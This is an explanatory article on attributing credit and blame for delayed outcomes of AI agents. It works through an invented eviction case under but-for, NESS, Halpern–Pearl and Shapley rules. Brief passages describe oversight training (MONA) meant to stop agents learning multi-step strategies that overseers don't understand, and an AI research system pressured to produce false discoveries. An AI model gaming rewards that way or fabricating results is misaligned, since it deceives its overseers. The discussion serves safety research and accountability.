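# Assigning credit and blame for the delayed outcomes of AI agents when causes are disputed

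## What it means to attribute a late outcome to an AI action

Attribution means working out how much of an outcome, good or bad, came from a particular action. Among AI systems, this is hardest for agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by acting in an environment such as a web browser, a company's files or an online claims service. An agent's actions may take effect long after the program has stopped running. In the meantime, people read what it produced, other software processes it, and chance events intervene. By the time someone has lost money or found a job, several people and systems have contributed to the result, and the people involved may disagree about which contributions mattered.

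AI researchers have long worked on a narrower version of this problem. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, observed that a game of chess involves many decisions but ends in a single win or loss, and asked how a learning machine could divide the credit for the result among them. Researchers still call this the credit assignment problem. It is harder outside games. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that feedback on most real decisions is late and noisy and carries very little information about causes, so a lucky result looks much like an earned one. AI agents' runs have also grown long. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that an agent may take from 10 to more than 100 turns on a task and learn only at the end whether it succeeded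 or failed.

In this literature, "credit" means the share of an outcome, good or bad, that a method assigns to one action or actor, so it includes blame. There is no agreed formula for it. A survey by Pignatelli and colleagues found that researchers share an informal idea of credit but measure different things. The measures all take a situation, an action and an outcome of interest, and return a quantity for the action's influence on that outcome. The survey illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem in which the agent's first move alone determines whether it will get a reward. Every later move on the winning path counts as optimal because no better move was available, but none of those moves contributed to the reward.

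### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a tenant who has fallen behind on rent asks an AI assistant to prepare a claim for rent support. The assistant completes and sends the forms but leaves out a required document. An officer at the benefits office, unaware of the missing document, enters the wrong income. The office refuses the claim, as it would have done after either error alone. Eight months later the landlord files for eviction, and the tenant loses the home.

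Four variables describe the case, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no. *A* is the assistant's error, *C* is the officer's error, *L* is the landlord's filing and *E* is the loss of the home. One rule connects them:

*E* = *L* and (*A* or *C*)

The part in brackets stands for the refusal. *L* appears separately because a refusal does not oblige a landlord to file; another landlord might have waited or agreed to a payment plan. Filing alone is not enough for the tenant to lose the home either, because with the support paid, the tenant could have cleared the debt and stayed. In the actual case, all four variables equal 1. If only *A* changes to 0, *E* is still 1, because the officer's error causes the refusal anyway. *E* also stays at 1 if only *C* changes. If *A* and *C* both change to 0, or if *L* does, the tenant keeps the home.

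This description leaves out the tenant's chance to appeal, the designer of the form and the company that built the assistant. A fuller model could give different answers.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The agent observes part of its environment, takes an action, and may then receive a reward, a number scoring what happened. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, what it did and what resulted in one run. For the assistant, the trajectory would include the tenant's request, the forms it opened, the file it sent and any score that followed.

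The return is the total reward of a trajectory, often with later rewards counted for less. If *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ the reward at the next, and so on, then

return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a step lasts one day, that γ is 0.99 and that the eviction carries a penalty of 100. Seen from the day of the omission, 240 days earlier, the penalty shrinks to about 9. With γ at 1 it keeps its full weight. But if the trajectory closes on the day the claim goes off, the eviction never enters the return at all, whatever the discount.

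A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. For example, "Had the assistant attached the document, the tenant would have kept the home" is a counterfactual, and it is false under the rule above. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, so anyone who asserts a counterfactual relies on a model of how events affect one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* says such a model determines the truth or probability of counterfactual claims and predicts the effects of interventions.

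The version most used in this field is the structural causal model. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) defines it by four parts: the variables that the model explains, the background factors that it takes as given, an equation that determines each explained variable from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. In the tenant case, the explained variables are *A*, *C*, *L* and *E*. The background factors are whatever made the assistant overlook the document, the officer enter the wrong figure and the landlord lose patience. To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst keeps the background factors as they were on that occasion, as far as the evidence reveals them, sets the variable in question to a different value and uses the equations to recalculate the variables that depend on it.

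That procedure differs from a forecast. To work out what would have happened to this tenant, we keep the officer's error fixed, because it did occur. A forecast for the next tenant has to allow for both possibilities, because we do not yet know whether the officer will make an error.

A reference action is the alternative against which one measures an action's effect. "The effect of leaving out the document" has no definite size until somebody says what the assistant would have done instead: attach the document, send the file with a warning that it was incomplete, or decline the task. Zhang makes the alternative an explicit part of the definition. Credit becomes the expected difference

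*R*(action taken) − *R*(reference action)

where *R* is the reward at the end, both branches start from the same state, and the same arrangements govern everything that comes afterwards. Change the reference action and the formula measures something else.

Li and colleagues list several possible defaults, among them a random choice, a fixed earlier policy and the agent's own usual behaviour. The choice of default can matter a great deal, because a persistent fault can look almost harmless when an agent is compared with its own usual behaviour. Suppose the assistant leaves the document out of nine claims in ten, and the officer makes no mistake on a particular claim. Compared with attaching the document, leaving it out raises the chance of refusal from 0 to 100 per cent. Compared with the assistant's usual behaviour, it raises the chance only from 90 to 100 per cent, so the omission receives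 a tenth as much blame.

### Three uses of attribution

Developers who train an agent want to know which kinds of action to make more likely. They care about an action's average effect over many runs, and one tenant's case is a single sample. Suppose officers enter the wrong income in one claim in 50. In the other 49, if nothing else is wrong, the missing document alone decides the result. It is therefore worth training the agent not to omit the document, even though including it would not have saved this tenant's home.

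An overseer, a person or system that can approve, stop or correct an agent's actions, has to rely on a forecast when deciding before the result is known. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", builds that forecast into training. The agent learns from its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. Training does not credit or blame the action for its actual later consequences. This is meant to stop the agent from learning multi-step strategies that earn high reward in ways the overseer does not understand and would not want.

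Choosing what the overseer should look at is still hard. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that runs scientific experiments. If approval depends on statistically significant results, the system is again under pressure to produce false discoveries. If approval depends only on following a plan registered in advance, the system may be too constrained to discover anything. The tenant case is easier. An overseer with a list of required documents could have stopped the incomplete claim without knowing anything about the officer or the landlord.

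An incident reviewer works backwards from one event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as reconstructing what happened and why, mainly to prevent further incidents. That usually means looking for causes that preceded the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces a chain of causes from the agent's training and design, through the conditions in which it worked, to its error. A reviewer of the tenant case might discover that the claims website never showed the assistant the full list of documents.

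Official definitions include indirect harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same words for serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an indirect example similar to the tenant's, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and the person then cannot get a loan. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft and says the Act's rules for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027.

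The draft treats a malfunction as a cause of a particular harm if the harm would have been avoided, or would probably have been avoided, had the system worked properly. This is the but-for test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. Under the rule for *E*, the landlord's filing passes this test, but the assistant's and the officer's conduct does not. Few people would accept that as a full account of why the tenant lost the home.

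### Good bets with bad results

In the tenant case, a bad action made no difference to the outcome. An action can also be the best one available and still cause harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant can send a complete claim through an online portal, which loses 2 claims in 100, or by post, which loses 10 in 100. It picks the portal, the portal loses the claim, and the tenant ends up without a home. An overseer who knew the figures should have approved that choice, and developers should keep encouraging it, because the portal loses fewer claims. Yet a reviewer will conclude that the choice very probably caused this loss, because a posted claim would have had a 90 per cent chance of arriving (assuming that the two routes fail independently). A reviewer's finding of cause is therefore a poor guide for training unless someone also checks how the action performs in general.

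Luck can also make a pointless action look useful. Li and colleagues built a small test environment for this problem, in which the agent's first move sends it down one of two branches. Its last move decides whether it gets the reward on one branch, but a coin toss decides on the other, so the last move should get no credit for a win there. None of the prominent existing methods they examined gave every move its proper credit, even in this simple setting. Luck averages out over enough runs, but a developer who waits eight months for each batch of outcomes gets few chances to correct a mistaken lesson.

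### Where the disputes come from

People who accept every recorded fact of the tenant case can still disagree about credit, and there are five main sources of disagreement.

- The choice of reference action is open to argument, because the assistant's work looks poor beside a complete file and perhaps quite good beside what the tenant would have sent without help.
- Causes can overlap, as when the assistant's developer and the benefits office each reply that the other's error would have led to refusal anyway (a pattern called overdetermination, as distinct from preemption, in which one sufficient cause takes effect before another can).
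- People make their own choices in between, and although the law sometimes treats a later person's voluntary and seriously wrongful act as breaking the causal chain, one of the questions it handles under the name of proximate cause, a landlord who lawfully files for eviction may not fit that description.
- The past cannot be rerun, for a developer may give the assistant the same request again but cannot restore the officer, the landlord and the eight months as they were.
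- Some outcomes arrive after the decision about reward, so that by the time of the eviction the developer may long since have scored the claim a success for going off on time, and trained the assistant on that score.

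## Formal definitions of what caused a particular event

The assistant's developer and the benefits office both rely on the but-for test when each replies that the other's error would have led to refusal anyway. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed other definitions of cause, and applying them to the tenant case leads to different conclusions. All of these definitions concern actual cause, meaning what caused one particular event, rather than how often missing documents lead to refusals in general.

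### The but-for test and Lewis's chains

*Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) expresses the but-for test using structural causal models. *X* = *x* caused *Y* = *y* if both variables actually had those values and some other value of *X* would have given *Y* a different value. An analyst checks this by replacing the equation for *X* with that other value and recalculating, which leaves earlier events unchanged.

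Under the tenant rule, *E* = *L* and (*A* or *C*), changing only *A* or only *C* leaves *E* at 1, so neither the assistant's mistake nor the officer's counts as a cause under the test. Only the landlord's filing counts as a cause, although it was the only one of the three acts that was not a mistake.

The test is known to fail in cases of overdetermination and preemption. Hitchcock illustrates preemption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who are ready to throw stones at a window. Billy lets Suzy go first, but would have thrown if she had not. Her stone breaks the window. The window would have broken even without her throw, so her throw fails the test, yet most people would say she broke the window.

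To repair the but-for test, the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event can cause another through a chain of events, each of which passes the test with respect to the next. Suzy's throw made the stone fly, and the flying stone broke the window. If the stone had vanished in mid-air, the window would have survived, because Billy had seen Suzy throw and held back, so no other stone was coming. Both links in the chain pass the test, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

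Tracing a chain of causes does not help the tenant. Suppose the analyst adds a variable *R* for the refusal, with *R* = *A* or *C*. A chain from the assistant's error would have to start with a change in *R*, but *R* would have the same value without the error. Tracing chains can also count events as causes when few people would accept them as such. If the assistant omits the document, a caseworker may notice and obtain it, and the office may then approve the claim. The omission prompted the caseworker to act, and that action secured the approval, so the omission counts as a cause of the approval. Hitchcock gives an example of the same form, in which Billy blocks Suzy's stone, as evidence that causation does not always pass along a chain.

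### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", starts from sufficiency instead. Wright (2001) states in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that a condition contributed to a result if and only if it was necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result. He developed the test from a 1959 book by Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré.

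The tenant case contains two such sets. The missing document and the landlord's filing were together enough to cause the loss of the home, but the filing alone would not have been, so the assistant's error contributed. The wrong income figure and the filing form another sufficient set, so the officer's error also contributed. The filing belongs to both sets, so all three acts are causes.

Wright deals with preemption by requiring that every condition in the sufficient set actually held. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either could have destroyed alone, both are causes. If one fire arrives after the other has already destroyed the house, it is not a cause, because its sufficient set would have to include the house still standing when it arrived, and that condition did not hold.

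The test also covers harm that builds up from many small contributions. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners each released a small amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single discharge was necessary or sufficient for the harm. But if it took *N* discharges to cause the harm, each one was a necessary element of a sufficient set containing itself and *N* − 1 others.

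Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, doubt that Wright's test solves the problem of preemption. In one of their cases, a collapsed bridge stops a ship, and a second bridge further up the river has also collapsed. Wright holds that the upper collapse did not contribute to the ship's failure to arrive, because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress answer that the upper collapse, together with the ship's position and the laws of nature, also guarantees that the ship will not arrive. They argue that Wright can exclude the upper collapse only by requiring *causal* sufficiency, which makes his definition of cause circular.

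Wright accepts that the NESS test needs a causal notion of sufficiency, and he requires every condition in the relevant causal law to hold in the case at hand. Defining causation this way is circular, but the circularity matters more to a philosopher than to an incident reviewer. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) shows that structural equations can serve as Wright's causal laws. A reviewer who already has the equations can use them to find which causes took effect without first defining causation.

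A further difficulty is that, on a strict reading, nothing is sufficient for an outcome that depends on chance. The refusal made it likely that the landlord would file, but did not guarantee it. Analysts can avoid this problem by moving the uncertainty into the background factors, as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) describes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Each setting of those factors then determines whether the action was a cause, and the analyst reports the probability that it was.

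### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that keeps the but-for comparison and lets the analyst make it under altered circumstances. In the tenant case, the analyst may suppose that the officer made no error. The assistant's error then decides the outcome, so it counts as a cause. It is hard to say which alterations are fair. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes an example in which one man loads a second man's gun, which is never fired, while a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The 2001 definition made the loading of the unfired gun a cause of the death. A 2005 revision corrected this, but other counterexamples followed.

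Halpern's 2015 version is simpler and stricter. The analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Let *X* stand for one or more variables. In a given model with given background factors, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set *W* of other variables (it may be empty) and an alternative setting *x*′ such that, with *W* held at its actual values and *X* set to *x*′, the outcome does not occur.
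- **AC3.** *X* is minimal, so that no smaller selection from it meets AC1 and AC2.

If *X* consists of several variables, each of them is "part of a cause". Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in this sense.

Every event in the simple tenant model happened, so all of them meet AC1. The assistant's error alone fails AC2. When *A* is set to 0, *C* equals 1 whether the analyst freezes *C*, *L*, both or neither, so *E* stays at 1. The officer's error alone fails AC2 for the same reason. Setting both *A* and *C* to 0 changes *E* to 0, so the two errors together meet AC2. They also meet AC3, because neither error meets AC2 alone. The two errors together are therefore a cause of the loss of the home, and each is part of a cause. The landlord's filing is a cause by itself because it passes the but-for test, and any single variable that passes that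 test meets the Halpern–Pearl conditions with *W* empty.

### The same case with the order of checks

Suppose a reviewer now learns that the benefits office checks documents first and stops at the first fault. The office refused the claim over the missing document, and nobody there ever assessed the income figure. Two new variables record this. *D* is 1 if the office refuses because of a document, and *I* is 1 if it refuses because of income. The equations become:

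*D* = *A*

*I* = *C* and not *D*

*E* = *L* and (*D* or *I*)

On the day, *D* was 1 and *I* was 0. To test whether the assistant's error was a cause, the analyst freezes *I* at 0 and sets *A* to 0. Then *D* is 0, both grounds for refusal are absent, and the tenant keeps the home, so the assistant's error is now a cause by itself. The officer's error is not a cause by itself, because with *C* at 0 the missing document still leads to refusal, whatever else the analyst freezes. Nor is it part of a cause, because any set that includes it and meets AC2 contains a smaller set that meets AC2 without it. The model has the same structure as the version of the stone-throwing story in which both children throw and Suzy's stone hits first.

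Under the but-for test, the assistant is still not a cause in this model, because a complete file would have gone on to the income check and failed there.

The model could also record the grounds for refusal differently. Suppose the office checks everything and sends one of three letters, citing a document fault only, an income fault only, or both. The tenant received the letter citing both. If the analyst holds the other two letters at "not sent" and sets *A* to 0, the letter citing both is not sent either. The claim is then no longer refused, so the assistant's error is a full cause. The same reasoning applies to the officer's error. Halpern uses this approach for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started, and defends the result by arguing that a modeller who includes such variables cares how the outcome came about.

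| Model of the refusal | But-for test | NESS | Modified Halpern–Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either error leads to refusal | Neither error | Both errors | Each error is part of a cause |
| Documents first, stop at the first fault | Neither error | Assistant's error only | Assistant's error only |
| A separate letter for each combination of faults | Neither error | Both errors | Each error is a cause |

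### Which variables belong in the model

These verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes, so an interested party can influence a verdict by choosing the variables. Halpern shows that if someone adds a variable only for "the match started the fire without lightning", lightning becomes the sole cause and the match no longer counts as one. In the tenant case, a modeller who cared only about whether the assistant was to blame could write equations much like those for the office that stops at the first fault, even if the real office did not stop there. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength because it moves the argument to which model better represents the world, which is fair as long as people actually argue about the model.

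Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables in a causal model is partly subjective. Once the variables are chosen, however, the equations are right or wrong, because they describe what would happen under interventions. They do not think any rule will pick out one correct set of variables, but they give several grounds for defending or attacking a choice.

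If the dispute is about which of two candidate causes produced the outcome, the model must include a variable whose value would differ depending on which one did. In a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. In the tenant's case, it is the office's reason for refusing the claim, so the office's decision record may matter more than anything in the assistant's trajectory.

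A verdict should also hold up as variables are added to the model. If it keeps flipping, a lawyer has good reason to attack any one version of the model, but if it settles, there is strong reason to accept the verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that adding steps along an existing route, such as a variable for posting the refusal letter, usually doesn't change the verdict. Adding the order of checks did change it, because that opened a new route from the document fault to whether anyone looked at the income.

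The values each variable can take also matter. If *A* can only be 0 or 1, the model cannot represent an assistant that sends an incomplete file with a clear warning, which might have led the tenant to find the document. The values must also exclude one another and cover the possibilities that matter. A single variable with the values "refused over a document" and "refused over income" leaves out the case of no refusal, so in the model no change to the assistant's conduct could save the home.

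Halpern and Hitchcock also advise using separate variables for the same kind of event at different times, which matters when outcomes are delayed. Suppose that, with a complete file, the office would have taken two months longer to refuse the claim over income, and the eviction would have come in month ten instead of month eight. The assistant's omission is then a but-for cause of the tenant losing the home in month eight, but not of losing it within the year. A reviewer who cares about two extra months of shelter should use the description that specifies the month. But an outcome can be described too specifically. Fumerton and Kress point out that, with enough detail, a passer-by whose gravity slightly deflects a bullet becomes a cause of the victim's death.

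### Defaults and normality

Even a well-chosen set of equations may not be enough to determine what caused an event. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a man's coffee, although the would-be poisoner has changed his mind. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. This "or" has the same structure as the one in the forest fire example, so any definition based only on the equations must classify the needless antidote and the lightning alike, though most people would not.

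Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, added a theory of what is normal to the definition of causation. In the version Halpern and Hitchcock use, each possible world (a complete assignment of values to the variables) has a rank, with 0 being the most normal. When looking for a world in which the outcome doesn't occur, the analyst may consider only worlds at least as normal as the actual one.

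The change helps most with omissions. In one example, a hospital has 100 doctors, one of them is assigned to a patient, and nobody treats him. He would have recovered if any of them had treated him, so under the equations alone, every doctor's inaction is a cause of his continued illness. Halpern and Hitchcock give the actual world rank 2, a world in which the assigned doctor treats the patient rank 1, and a world in which another doctor steps in rank 3. The analyst may use the rank 1 world but not the rank 3 world, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. In the same way, a reviewer could count the assistant's failure to attach the document as a cause without also counting every neighbour's failure to offer to check the form.

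Halpern and Hitchcock note that "normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality requires, what an institution's policy allows or how a part is supposed to function. In an experiment they cite, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a department where administrative assistants were allowed to take pens and professors were not. An assistant and a professor each took a pen, and people were more inclined to call the professor's act a cause, although the two acts were otherwise alike.

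For an AI agent, normal as "frequent" and normal as "functioning properly" can give different verdicts on cause. Take the assistant that leaves out the document in nine claims in ten, on a claim where the officer makes no mistake. If normal means frequent, a complete file is abnormal, so the analyst is not allowed to use the world with the complete file, and the omission is not a cause. If normal means functioning properly, the complete file is the normal case and the omission is a cause. Proper functioning seems the better standard for a reviewer, since frequency would excuse a fault for being common. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as normal enough, but they offer research on human judgement and legal standards as grounds for criticising a ranking.

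### Objections and rival definitions

Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of that name, argue that adding normality to the modified definition undermines its best results. In the tenant case, when the office stops at the first fault, the assistant's error is the sole cause only if the analyst can use a world with a complete file, a wrong income figure and no refusal over income. The office fails to do its job there, so that world looks less normal than what happened. If the analyst excludes it for that reason, the assistant's error is no longer a cause by itself, and the two errors are again a joint cause. Halpern replies, in the parallel stone-throwing case, that such a world "does not seem so abnormal". Rosenberg and Glymour find this arbitrary, and they report similar trouble with his later proposals, which compare candidate causes by how normal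 their best supporting worlds are or by how many interventions those worlds require. Their criticism is persuasive on this example. A reviewer may do better to use normality to screen out remote omissions, but not to decide between two faults that both occurred.

Rosenberg and Glymour also object to the modified definition without normality. In their example, a gang leader shoots a man, and a henchman, who always does what the leader does, shoots at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. Under the modified definition, the leader is a cause, but the henchman is not even part of one. If the leader had not fired, the henchman would not have fired either, so changing the leader's action alone saves the victim. Rosenberg and Glymour call the verdict on the henchman morally intolerable. Even if the henchman's obedience is only probable, the probability that he is a cause remains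 zero.

Rosenberg and Glymour report that Halpern endorses the result. They accept it for machines, where an engineer repairing a fault should replace the component that drives the others. A similar defence could apply to an AI agent that passes a harmful instruction to copies of itself, if the purpose is to find what to fix, but it is much weaker if the copies could have refused. Wright's test counts the henchman as a cause because his shot was sufficient by itself. The modified definition also counts him if the model has separate variables for "only the leader's shot landed", "only the henchman's shot landed" and "both landed", but this again makes the verdict depend on the modeller.

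Quantities raise a different problem. Wright considers a version of the sewage case in which the harm requires 15 discharges and two polluters make 15 and 11. Under NESS, both contributed, since the smaller polluter's 11 discharges and four of the larger polluter's form a sufficient set. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, if each polluter is a single variable, only the larger polluter is a cause. Without it, only 11 discharges remain and there is no harm, so it is a cause alone, and any cause that included both polluters would fail AC3. If each of the 26 discharges has its own variable, any 12 of them together are a cause, so every discharge is part of one.

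When a variable has more than two possible values, an analyst also has to choose the alternative setting *x*′. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes this choice as trivial for yes-or-no variables and harder for others. Halpern and Spencer Peters have extended structural models to continuous quantities, but *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) notes that they did not define actual cause for the extended models.

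Beckers tries to combine NESS with a counterfactual condition. He shows that a definition he had proposed with Joost Vennekens is equivalent to two requirements. The event must be a NESS cause of the outcome in the actual case, and some alternative to the event must exist that would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. In the simple tenant model, both errors qualify as causes because a complete file would have contributed nothing to the refusal. When the office stops at the first fault, the assistant's error does not qualify, because a complete file would have let the claim reach the income check and so would itself have contributed to the refusal. Beckers considers such results in cases of preemption a defect, and he weakens the second requirement in his "counterfactual NESS" definition to avoid them.

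In outline, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther leave open whether the outcome occurred and check whether adding the cause to what remains brings the outcome about. They don't ask what would have happened without the cause. In the simple tenant model, an analyst who knows only that the landlord filed cannot say whether the tenant lost the home. Adding either that the document was missing or that the income figure was wrong is enough to show that the tenant did, so each error counts as a cause.

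No definition has won general agreement. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes two decades of proposals, counterexamples and new proposals, among which Halpern and Pearl's work remains the most influential. It adds that some authors now argue for keeping several definitions. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts aware of it increasingly do too. The differences matter less to a reviewer than they may seem to, because NESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition both implicate the assistant in all three models in the table. The but-for test does not implicate it in any of them.

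A harder problem is that these definitions need a finished model. *From Type to Token* (2026) notes that the Halpern–Pearl approach takes the equations and background factors as given and offers no method for estimating them from data. In a 2024 paper listed on PhilArchive, Enno Fischer similarly argues that model-based definitions are viable in law only if someone can provide suitable models of legal cases. The equations in the tenant case were stipulated. In a real case, a reviewer might reconstruct the office's checks from its records, but would have much weaker evidence for an equation that predicts what a particular landlord does eight months after a refusal.

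### Intent, knowledge and fault

Under all three tests in the table, the landlord's filing is a cause of the loss of the home in every version of the model. The results do not depend on the filing being lawful or the errors being mistakes. Wright intends this, because he treats causation as a question of fact, separate from whether the conduct was wrongful and how far legal responsibility for its consequences should extend. Considering normality reintroduces some of these judgements, which is one reason to record separately any verdict that depends on it.

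Definitions of causation also leave out what the agent knew. Halpern gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. Only that marksman causes the prisoner's death, but all ten took the same chance of being the killer. Following work with Hana Chockler, Halpern therefore gives each a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman's degree of blame is the expected value, given what he knew, of his degree of responsibility, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how close his action came to being decisive.

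Halpern also describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The treatment is a cause of the death whatever the doctor knew, but blame depends on what the doctor knew and, in legal arguments, often on what the doctor should have known. If the claims website never displayed the full list of required documents, the assistant's omission is still a cause in the same models as before, but the case for blaming the assistant depends on whether it should have looked for the list elsewhere.

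## Dividing one outcome among several contributors

Once a reviewer decides that the assistant's error was a cause of the loss, the reviewer still has to decide how much of the loss to assign to it. That share depends heavily on the rule used. In the tenant case, the assistant's credit is 0, 1/2 or 1/6 under three well-known rules.

All three compare what happened with what would have happened under other combinations of conduct. Let *N* be the group of everyone whose conduct is in question, and let *v*(*S*) be the outcome when the members of a group *S* within *N* act as they did and everyone else in *N* takes their reference action. In the tenant case, the assistant's reference action is to attach the document, the officer's is to enter the right income, and the landlord's is not to file. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the tenant loses the home and 0 if not. It is 1 when *S* contains the landlord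 and at least one of the other two, and 0 otherwise.

### Leave-one-out credit

Under the simplest rule, an analyst removes or replaces one contribution and keeps the rest:

leave-one-out credit of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Researchers who train teams of agents call this a difference reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) traces the idea to David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer and defines it as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have had if one agent had taken a default action.

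If the assistant had attached the document and nothing else had changed, the tenant would still have lost the home, so the assistant's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. The officer's credit is 0 for the same reason. Without the landlord's filing, the tenant would have kept the home, so the landlord's credit is 1 − 0 = 1. This method is the but-for test expressed as a number, and it has the same problem with overlapping causes. The credits also don't have to add up to the outcome. They total 1 here, but if the officer had made no error, the assistant and the landlord would each have a credit of 1 for a single lost home.

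### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that shrinks as causes overlap but does not vanish:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes an analyst must make before the outcome depends on the action. Something that is not a cause has degree 0. Chockler and Halpern use the original Halpern–Pearl definition of cause, under which the analyst may suppose that the officer made no error.

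The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner cast a decisive vote and has degree 1, while the five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

In the tenant case, the assistant's error becomes decisive after one change, correcting the officer's figure, so the assistant's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The officer's is also 1/2, and the landlord's is 1. These degrees add up to 2 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a whole.

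Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. If three components each have degree 1/3 for keeping a service running, the service survives the loss of any two.

### The Shapley value

Two companies splitting a compensation payment, or a jury dividing fault into percentages, need shares that add up to the whole. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that guarantees this. A contributor's Shapley value is the average difference that contributor makes, over all the orders in which the contributors could join:

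φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, where *n* is the number of contributors and |*S*| is the number in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the contributors in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Three contributors can join in six orders. In the two orders where the landlord comes first, the home is lost at the first error, which the assistant makes in one order and the officer in the other. In the other four orders, at least one error has already been made when the landlord files, so the filing causes the loss. The assistant and the officer therefore get a share of 1/6 each, and the landlord gets 4/6.

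| Rule | Assistant | Officer | Landlord | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

The case for the Shapley value rests on axioms, which are properties that a fair division ought to have. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate a known theorem that it is the only rule with these three:

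- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry.** Two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Contribution monotonicity.** A contributor who adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another gets at least as large a share.

It follows that someone who never makes any difference gets nothing.

The three rules have different uses. A developer can use leave-one-out credit to check whether correcting the assistant alone would have saved this home, which it would not have. An engineer can use the degree of responsibility to see how many other faults were hiding the effect of this one. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill. In the election example, each voter in an 11–0 win has a leave-one-out credit of 0, a degree of responsibility of 1/6 and a Shapley value of 1/11. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter has a leave-one-out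 credit of 1, a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/6.

Unlike leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility can depend on which fault actually led to the refusal. Suppose again that the benefits office checks documents first and stops at the first fault, so that nobody looked at the income figure. Every combination of conduct still leads to the same outcome as before, so leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value do not change, and the officer still gets 1/6. But the assistant's degree of responsibility rises to 1, because the office did not in fact refuse over income and holding that fact fixed does not count as a change. The officer's error is no longer a cause and has degree 0. Chockler and Halpern find the same pattern when Suzy's stone hits first, though Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2 if the analyst rules out the scenario in which Billy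 throws and misses.

Shapley values depend on whom the analyst lists as a contributor. The landlord's side might consist of an owner and a letting agent who both have to approve the filing. If they are listed separately, they get 5/12 each, or 5/6 together, and the assistant's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although nobody's conduct has changed. A company that wants a smaller share therefore has a reason to argue for listing more contributors.

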